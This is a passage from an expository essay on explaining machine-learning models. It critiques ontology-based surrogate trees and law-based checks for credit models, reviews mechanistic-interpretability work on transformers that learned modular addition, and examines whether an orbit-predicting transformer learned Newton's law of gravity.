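The main objection to this method is that an ontology describes the domain, and the network may not use the same concepts. XPLAIN built its program from the medical theory, so a reason taken from the theory also explained why the program behaved as it did. The loan network, however, was trained before the ontology was used. Confalonieri and Guizzardi themselves list aligning a statistical model's data with semantic knowledge as one of the main challenges for explanations of this kind.

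The added knowledge doesn't justify the decisions either. An ontology that classes male and female as genders provides what Clancey called structural knowledge, but it contains no reason why gender should affect a loan decision. The tree is therefore still a shallow explanation, with a different choice of features.

That choice can mislead an auditor. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees could expose discrimination, and give the gender question as an example. But Trepan Reloaded favoured gender partly because it was a general concept. An auditor who saw it at the top of the tree might conclude that it mattered most to the network, even though marital status had more influence.

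The opposite mistake, omitting a feature that the model uses, may be more serious. One version of the bank's formula in the first section added 5 points for applicants born under Capricorn. No sensible ontology of lending includes star signs, so Trepan Reloaded would never include them in its tree, while the original Trepan could discover the bonus. Features that don't belong in the domain theory are often the ones an auditor most needs to find, such as the photographer's tag in the horse pictures.

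Defenders of the method have a good reply to the charge that the trees are merely plausible stories. We can measure how often a tree's predictions match the network's, and adding the ontology hardly changed this. If an imported concept badly misrepresented the network, the predictions should match less often. They match on nine loans out of ten, which would not happen if the explanation were unrelated to the network's decisions.

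However, a tree can agree with a model in most cases and still miss a rule the model uses. The Capricorn bonus affects only Capricorns who would otherwise score from 15 up to just under 20. If a twelfth of applicants are Capricorns and a fifth of those score in that range, the bonus changes one decision in 60. A tree that ignored star signs could agree with the model more than 98% of the time. High agreement is also easy to achieve when most decisions are the same. If a network approves 90% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone agrees with it in 90% of cases.

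Features can also stand in for one another. The loan trees no longer used credit history or education, but their agreement with the network fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Perhaps the network made little use of those features, or other features carried the same information about these applicants. The two possibilities lead to different predictions about an applicant whose credit history improves while everything else stays the same. Anyone with access to the network could test this by changing that one input. To test a concept that isn't an input, such as financial stability, they would have to look for it among the network's internal variables, which Trepan never examines.

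### Checking predictions against written laws

Another way to use domain knowledge is to leave the model alone and check each of its predictions. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, based their method on the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of explanation, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions:

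C₁, …, Cₙ, L₁, …, Lₘ ⊢ h

The C's are facts about an applicant, the L's are laws of lending, h is the prediction, and ⊢ means that h follows logically. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, first predicts whether the applicant is a good or bad credit risk. A second program then tries to deduce the same answer from 15 laws that the researchers wrote by hand. If it succeeds, it turns the laws it used into an explanation; otherwise, it issues a warning.

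The researchers used records of 1,000 German credit applicants, 300 of them for testing. They reported 97% accuracy, which is unusually high for this dataset, and found that all 300 predictions were consistent with the laws.

That consistency means little, because the laws can support opposite answers. One law classes applicants under 25 with long loans as high risk, while another classes anyone with a loan of more than 12 months as not high risk. For a 22-year-old with a three-year loan, the program can find support for whichever answer the forest gives. The same is true of a homeowner with three existing loans, because one law counts owning a house as a sign of low risk and another counts having three existing loans as a sign of high risk.

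A sample explanation also uses the law about loans of more than 12 months, citing the loan's length as a reason for predicting good credit. In the German data, longer loans went bad more often. A forest trained on these records probably treated the long loan as a sign of bad credit and predicted good credit for other reasons. The explanation would then be wrong about both the model and the borrowers, even though it follows from the stated law.

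In another case, the forest predicted bad credit, and the deductive explanation was that the applicant had no checking account. LIME gave the largest negative weight to the applicant's status as a foreign worker. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino preferred the deductive explanation because it appealed to banking norms, but a bank that suspected discrimination would need to know which feature had mattered more. LIME could be wrong, so the better test would be to rerun the forest with only the applicant's foreign-worker status changed. Checking against the written laws would not have revealed a problem, since under one of them, not being a foreign worker counts in an applicant's favour.

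A study with users was still being planned. In a later paper, *Extended Nomological Deductive Reasoning (eNDR) for Transparent AI Outputs*, Hakizimana acknowledges that the first version was limited to static, deterministic settings, and proposes tests on heart disease data that would include a measure of users' trust.

### Testing rules on the model itself

Some recent methods use formal rules but stay closer to the model's behaviour. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a surrogate tree to a classifier and lets users query it, stating their requirements and background knowledge as linear constraints. In one example, two credit models refused an applicant. ReasonX showed that both would have granted the loan if the applicant had no car lease and had asked for between 8,000 and 10,000 euros. The bank can easily check such an answer by entering a request for 8,500 euros and no lease into the original models.

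*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) makes such agreement part of the definition of a rule. It covers language models that receive documents from a search before they answer. A rule is valid only if the model always gives the stated output when the rule's conditions hold. Suppose a model receives five documents, and the proposed rule is that it recommends a certain drug whenever the second document is present. The other four documents can each be present or absent, so the rule is valid only if the model recommends the drug in all 16 combinations.

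This standard is stricter than Trepan's average agreement and doesn't depend on whether the rule sounds medically reasonable. A valid rule is still shallow because it doesn't show what the model took from the second document or whether the recommendation was good.

### Reasoning from the knowledge itself

The objection about borrowed knowledge does not apply when the system makes its decisions from that knowledge. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a program that represents a case as a knowledge graph, a network of facts and relations. The program applies every legal rule whose conditions the case meets, then removes the conclusions that exceptions or higher-priority rules override. The rules in its explanation are the ones that produced the decision, as in MYCIN. Translating the law into rules or the case into facts can still introduce errors.

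Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, apply the same principle to robots. They criticize explainable AI research for settling for post hoc rationales. Their agents interpret language, reason and make decisions using an ontology. The researchers use machine learning for tasks they think users don't need explained, such as moving and recognizing objects.

In a simulation, a man called Danny asks a ground vehicle and a drone to find his lost keys. Before the vehicle can carry out its plan for finding a lost object, it must know the object's type, what it looks like and where its owner last saw it. Danny's request gives only the type, so the vehicle asks him about the other two. Panels on the screen show how the agents interpreted the request, their agenda and the steps of their reasoning. Someone who read the panels could correctly predict that the vehicle would ask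 fewer questions if Danny described the keys at the start.

These explanations are faithful because the plan on the screen is the one that controls the robots. But people have to write the ontology and the plans, and the demonstration covers one simple task in one apartment. The panels also leave out the learned parts, including how the robots move and how they search each area. If the vision system mistook the keys for a toy, the panels could show sound reasoning from that false observation but not explain the mistake.

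## Small networks that learned modular addition

Trepan and LIME explain a network without examining its internal variables. Researchers have examined such variables closely in small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 hours is one full turn of the hand plus 3 hours. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

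In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots, on this task. It took in two numbers, scored each of the 113 possible answers, and predicted the one with the highest score. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

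The right answers and the reasons for them are no mystery here, so what remains to explain is how the network finds them.

### The same Shapley values for every sum

Suppose a network adds perfectly, and we want the Shapley values for 20 + 30 = 50. Let the score be 1 if the network outputs 50 and 0 otherwise. We replace each missing number with a random value from 0 to 112.

- With both numbers missing, the average output is 1/113, because one pair in 113 adds up to 50.
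- With only one number present, the average is still 1/113, because exactly one value of the other number gives 50.
- With both present, the output is 1.

So the first number to arrive contributes nothing, and the second contributes 112/113. Averaging over the two orders gives each number a share of (1 − 1/113)/2, or about 0.496.

The shares are the same for every other sum. They correctly show that both numbers matter equally, but they would be the same for a network that had learned to subtract, or for a lookup table that stored all 12,769 answers and did no arithmetic.

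Any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including Shapley values, must give the same explanation for two models whose outputs always match. A picture of a horse without the tag was enough to separate the two horse detectors, but the adding network and the lookup table give the same answers for all 12,769 possible pairs. Telling them apart requires either looking inside the models or using a more detailed output, such as the scores for all 113 candidates.

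### Numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues found that their network represented numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding these angles gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3.

The network did not store the angles themselves. It represented each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combined them as in two identities from school trigonometry:

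cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210° and 240°, the cosine of the sum is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The only position on the dial with these values is 90°.

The last step gives each candidate answer a score. If z is the candidate's angle, its score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The correct answer, 3, scores 1 because the angles cancel. The hours next to it, 2 and 4, score 0.87, and the hour opposite it, 9, scores −1.

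On a single dial with 113 hours, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network avoided this problem by using five dials at once, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a dial with frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around k times, so adding 1 moves the hand by k × 360/113 degrees. At frequency 52, that is 166°, almost to the opposite side. If all five dials counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

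Here the same mathematics provides both the mechanism and the justification, which were separate in the loan example. The identities describe the network's steps, and because they hold for all angles, they also prove that the steps give the right answer for pairs outside the training set.

### Removing frequencies

Finding waves inside a network doesn't prove that it uses them. Six frequencies stood out in the layer where the numbers enter the network, but the later layers made significant use of only five. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the network and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability.

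| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | The loss rises significantly |
| Remove almost everything except the five frequencies | The loss falls by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | The loss rises by 3% and accuracy stays the same |
| Block the ten signals that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies | The network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability |

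This is strong evidence that the waves produce the answers. The second result also suggests that the rest of the network's activity was mostly left over from earlier in training.

The explanation also let the researchers detect a change during training that the network's answers did not reveal. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the losses on the training pairs and on the other pairs stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies hurt the network's performance more and more, even on the training pairs. The network was moving from memorized answers to the trigonometric method while still answering the training pairs correctly. Its performance on the other pairs improved suddenly only when it shed what it had memorized, and the researchers could not predict when that would happen.

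### Clock or pizza

The finding did not hold for every similar network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The two kinds differed in attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. The strength of attention depended on the input in one kind, as in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and was fixed and equal for both numbers in the other.

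Zhong and colleagues called the method described above the "clock". They argued that the clock needs attention to multiply cosines and sines, which fixed attention can't do. The networks with fixed attention seemed to use a different method, which the researchers called the "pizza" because it works inside the circle.

The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On a 12-hour clock, the halfway point between 7 and 8 is at 225°, close to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their halfway point is at 45°, directly across the dial. Doubling that angle also gives 90°. All pairs that add up to 3 have their halfway points on this line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line a point is on.

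This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The difference appears in the formulas for the scores:

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

For 7 and 8, the extra factor is 0.97, so it barely changes the scores. For 1 and 7, it is 0, so every candidate gets the same score. Using several dials mostly solves this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another.

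Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test a network with fixed attention. When they removed all but one of its dials, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely on numbers that were certain distances apart, as the pizza formula predicts. With three dials it reached 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three dials, and with one dial, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. Some of their other networks didn't arrange the numbers in circles.

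The pizza account still left out how a network doubles an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that it did by listing the results for every input, which is much like describing it with a lookup table. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total approximates an integral:

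∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − z)

The integral runs once around the circle, s is the angle of the halfway point, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The angle s goes in and 2s comes out. The network's estimate was off by only 3% to 5% on average.

Yip and colleagues also noticed something odd about the scores of a complete pizza network.

| Scores that the formulas had to match | Variation explained by clock formula | Variation explained by pizza formula |
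|---|---|---|
| From one dial at a time (Zhong and colleagues) | 75% | 99% |
| From a complete network (Yip and colleagues) | 98% | 86% |

The complete network's scores looked more like the clock's because most neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave helps the correct answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weakest. Someone who had only the scores would probably have named the wrong algorithm, so the more detailed output doesn't replace looking inside the network.

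### One algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. It could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so the number must be 10.

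This works because 91 = 7 × 13, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate groups, each made up of numbers close together on one dial. The neighbours of 10 are 2 and 18 on the dial with frequency 14, and 60 and 73 on the dial with frequency 52. Each dial leaves several plausible answers, but only the correct one fits well on all the dials.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus of 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer will beat every other by a tenth of its own score. Each tenfold increase in the modulus adds only about two more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different moduli and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted. One type of simple network instead learned every possible frequency, of which there are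 56 for a modulus of 113. The researchers don't know why adding another layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, reduces the number.

Whether this account is deeper depends on the question. It is more abstract and wider in scope by the measures in the first section, because it covers several kinds of network and many moduli. It can help someone predict how many frequencies a network will need for an untried modulus. But it can't be used to predict that a pizza network with one dial will fail on 1 + 7, because both the clock and the pizza fit the general recipe. The less abstract explanation is better for that question.

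Although this account is general, its prediction about frequencies suggests that it is specific enough to test. The prediction could have failed, because the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus, as it did in the exceptional networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a partly overlapping team, then argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the networks share more than a recipe. They compared the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in hundreds of trained networks. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should form a circle. Instead, they formed a filled disc, as in the pizza algorithm, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja's team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

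This is good evidence against the idea that attention does the multiplication in these networks. It doesn't show that the two types of network are the same in every respect. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call them nearly the same, and the test with one dial did separate them. The shape also depends on how the numbers enter the network. When the two numbers enter side by side instead of added together, the inputs to the neurons form a doughnut, which can be flattened into the disc.

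### What removing a part can show

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the usual evidence leaves mechanisms underdetermined, meaning that several accounts fit the same results. Removing a component can show that it matters, but the effect may fit different accounts of what the component does. In the adding networks, for example, removing an important frequency would impair the network whether it multiplied cosines and sines or took a halfway point. Other components may also compensate for a missing one, so the result depends partly on how the rest of the network changes in response.

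They recommend stating exactly what operation a component performs, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. The test with one dial did this well. The pizza formula predicted errors at particular distances between the numbers, while the clock formula did not.

Better experiments of this kind could settle whether attention multiplies, because only one answer can be true of a given network. But they may never show whether the real mechanism is the pizza algorithm or the approximate remainder theorem, because a network can fit both descriptions. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the level of description as a hypothesis too, and checking which description stays the same when researchers retrain the network or change its design. This test would favour the more abstract account in some cases, but the details of a particular network would still be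 real.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring a mechanistic explanation by using it to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short while keeping the guaranteed accuracy close to the real one.

Both conditions are necessary. Running the network on every possible input, which amounts to building a lookup table, proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long and requires no understanding of the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes only one line, but it also requires no understanding.

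Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. The network copied the number that received the most attention, and attention grew by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of 1 in the number's size.

The researchers used this knowledge to shorten the proof. To show that a network gets 3, 9, 50, 12 right, they only had to check simpler sequences such as 3, 3, 50, 12 and 9, 9, 50, 12. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a network that gets all of these right must also get the mixture right. Shorter proofs also relied on attention depending almost entirely on a number's size. The researchers had to assume the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation didn't cover.

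| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the rest of the explanation too | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shortest proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9% without a technique based on knowing that some parts of the network barely vary. The quality of the explanation also mattered. One simplification treated attention as depending only on the size of the number, and proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for the networks where this was closer to the truth.

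*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. The method can also show where an explanation doesn't apply. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it on networks that had learned mathematical operations related to modular addition. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand such networks, but the paper found a good deal of structure they had missed. Its own explanation led to useful guarantees for many networks, and many of the networks where it failed turned out to work differently.

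The main obstacle is the small, patternless errors that remain after simplification. They do little harm in practice, but a worst-case proof must allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. The possible total error grows as one part of the network feeds into the next, which can soon make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up.

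The adding networks have a similar gap. Yip and colleagues used their account of the rectangles to prove, without trying every input, that the error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound had some value, since an error of 100% would make the estimate useless, but the real error was 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. A weak guarantee doesn't mean that the explanation is wrong.

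The method also needs an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for recognizing pictures of horses.

### Why training finds this algorithm

Knowing how a trained network works doesn't explain why training produced that mechanism. Nanda and colleagues attributed grokking partly to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Weight decay favours the trigonometric method because it needs smaller weights than memorizing the answers does. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalized. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly contrasts the parts of a network that memorize with those that generalize. This helps explain why networks end up using the general method instead of memorizing, but not why that method uses waves.

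*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training as a competition between frequencies. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of them, and which one wins depends on how strong each frequency was at the start and how well its waves happened to line up. Weight decay later removes what is left of the others. On this account, chance largely determines which frequencies a network ends up using.

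*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that previous theory assumed from the start that waves were the right way to describe the weights. Training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

Another approach starts from two facts about addition, that neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers changes the sum. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network which has learned both facts will arrange the numbers in a closed loop. This could explain why very different networks find similar solutions. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as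 pictures. But the argument assumes that a network has already learned the two facts, and does not explain why it learns them during training.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that puzzles like grokking are each worth a separate explanation. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, they point out that grokking occurs mostly in small, artificial tasks, and they think explaining it in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. They want researchers to use it to test broader theories of how networks learn. They acknowledge that research on grokking has had some wider benefits, such as leading other researchers to discover a numerical problem in softmax, a standard function for turning scores into probabilities, and to develop a more stable version.

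Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a broader theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics and compare it to physics, whereas they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. It should start from the basic facts of training and eventually explain any assumptions it makes about the weights, including that they form waves. It would mostly predict overall properties, such as how performance changes with size, and they expect it to fail in many small or handmade cases. Such a theory could be very useful for large models and still not explain why one small network learned to add with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

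## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

The researchers who took apart the small adding networks found a compact principle inside them, but other networks may predict just as well without the principle people expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a transformer trained on planetary orbits that followed Newton's law of gravity. Its orbit forecasts were excellent, but on new tasks it did not behave as if it had learned that law.

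### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. An astronomer who knows a planet's ellipse can predict its path very accurately. Isaac Newton later gave the force behind the path:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also applies to situations that the ellipses do not describe.

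Suppose a planet travels in a circle of radius r around a star of mass M, and the star suddenly loses half its mass. Someone who knew only the planet's past orbit would expect it to continue unchanged. According to Newton's law of gravity, the planet moves at a speed of √(GM/r) and would need a speed of √(2GM/r) to escape. Halving M lowers the escape speed to √(GM/r), which is the speed the planet already has, so it leaves and never returns.

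Both rules are compact, and both answer some what-if questions. Newton's law answers many more, including questions about forces, which Kepler's ellipses don't mention.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the coordinates of the planets and the star every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next coordinates from the earlier ones, without being given the masses or the forces.

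On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a simple rule that predicts each planet will stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

A feature attribution for one of these predictions could show which past positions mattered most, but not whether the network used them to fit an ellipse, work out a force or do something else.

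### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are usually compatible with many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of those rules over others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on it when the examples in a new task fit more than one rule.

In Newtonian mechanics, a system's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two different records can end in the same state. For example, one might list a planet's positions every week and the other every six months, with both ending at the same moment. Any quantity that depends only on the state is then the same for both records.

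The probe works as follows:

1. Invent a small task in which the right answer is a simple function of the state. The orbit experiment used 100 such tasks, with 100 examples each.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further on those examples.
3. Run all the copies on the same set of new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how close the answers are across all the tasks.
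5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that learns the same tasks from the true state.

If a and b are two inputs and m is a fine-tuned copy, the closeness of their answers is

closeness(a, b) = −average of [m(a) − m(b)]²

where the average runs over the tasks. The value is 0 if the answers always match and becomes more negative as they move apart. A network that extrapolated from the Newtonian state would give about the same values as the oracle.

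The transformer's values were far from the oracle's. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. The test doesn't require any single task to have one correct extrapolation, because the probe measures which inputs the network treats alike.

### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

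For a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They made the task fairly easy by including two points from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses stay the same along an orbit, the network only had to infer how the force changed with distance.

They summarized the predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples, which they called galaxies.

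| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so they give a planet the same pull wherever it is. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an oracle that had the true state, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The search could therefore find the law when the predictions followed it.

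Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. Each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits the predictions well, a search for one may return a different poor fit for each sample. The safer conclusion is that the predictions followed no simple law of force.

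The result did not depend on having many planets or a very heavy star. In a version with two bodies of similar mass, symbolic regression gave m₁ / exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

A network that hasn't learned the expected principle may have learned a different one. One example comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the earlier moves. The transformer's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time.

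The state here is the board, and the invented tasks had yes-or-no answers that depended only on the board. This allows a simpler version of the probe, with two scores:

- Respecting state is how reliably the network gives the same answer for two games that have reached the same board.
- Distinguishing state is how reliably it gives different answers, across the tasks, for two games that have reached different boards.

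A network that always answered yes would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards that allow exactly the same moves (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

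The networks seem to have kept just enough information about the board to predict a legal move. This single generalization is a deep explanation of their mistakes because it suggests which boards they will confuse on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues found no comparable pattern for the orbits, and they suggest that the transformer relies on many separate rules of thumb. If so, a complete account of the transformer might be almost as long as the network itself.

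### A good reason that may not be the model's

Someone could still explain the transformer's forecasts using Newton's law of gravity. If asked why the transformer predicts that Mars will be in a certain place next week, they could answer that the Sun's gravity bends the planet's path by a certain amount. This is a good justification because it gives the real reason why the planet will be there and why the forecast is right.

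This explanation conflicts with the probe's results if it is taken as a description of the model. Someone who believed it would wrongly expect the transformer to fill in the missing forces after seeing a few of them. The explanation is true about the world but probably false about the model. The asthma graph had the opposite problem, because it described its model accurately but was misleading about the world.

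The mistake would matter most in unfamiliar situations. An engineer who thought the transformer applied Newton's law might trust its forecast for the star that loses half its mass, but the transformer's accuracy on ordinary orbits is no evidence that this forecast would be right.

### Changing what the network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a cause of the failure in how the coordinates entered the network. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Each bin started with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together.

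The network that the original team released had learned only a rough map of positions. The best linear readout of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the network's own numbers, the orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with such a poor map can't work out distances accurately, and so can't work out gravity either.

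Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than those that sorted coordinates into bins. The researchers then varied how many past positions a network received, and tested which quantities they could calculate from its internal activity with a linear formula.

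| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with two positions contained Newton's forces, and the one with 100 contained Kepler's ellipses. They chose two because of the form of Newton's equations. Over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t²

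The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration, which comes from the force, bends it.

This shows that a general-purpose transformer can acquire force-like variables. It is weaker evidence that the network learned Newton's law. By the formula above, any network that predicts accurately from two positions has to produce something close to the acceleration, even if it does so by interpolating between remembered cases. All the orbits were also around the same star, so the network did not have to learn how the force depends on mass. Finally, Liu and colleagues relied on reading variables out of the network, which is weaker evidence than changing them and observing how the forecast changes.

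In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), researchers read the board position from a chess model's internal activity and chose moves that would make this readout wrong. The readout made many errors, but the model still followed the rules well, so the readout had little to do with how the model chose its moves.

The networks with longer histories also made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's. The long-history network did learn a compact principle, the ellipse, but anyone who tested it only for forces would have missed it. This does not show that the original transformer also used ellipses, since it was trained on different data in a different format.

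Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the original task of predicting the next coordinates, but also trained the network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. The network's forecasts improved, even though the angular momentum output was not used to make them. But the researchers also found that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

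### Missing or merely unused

The probe may also have damaged what it was meant to detect. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, point out that fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a failure afterwards doesn't prove that the original network lacked the principle. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that linear readouts from the unchanged network had a correlation above 0.90 with gravity's inverse-square pattern. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

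They found that fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This would help explain why three of the five strange formulas contain only a mass.

The Othello results give another reason for doubt. A transformer with no previous training on Othello did at least as well on the probe as one trained on the game, scoring 0.71 for respecting state and 0.84 for distinguishing it. But when Vafa and colleagues taught both to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on the game evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Overall, though, Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on new tasks of this kind.

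Language models can fail to use a law they have learned. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of its 450 points, without telling them that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other points were poor, although their training texts included plenty of physics. Newer models might do better, but the example shows that failure on a new task doesn't prove a model hasn't learned the principle.

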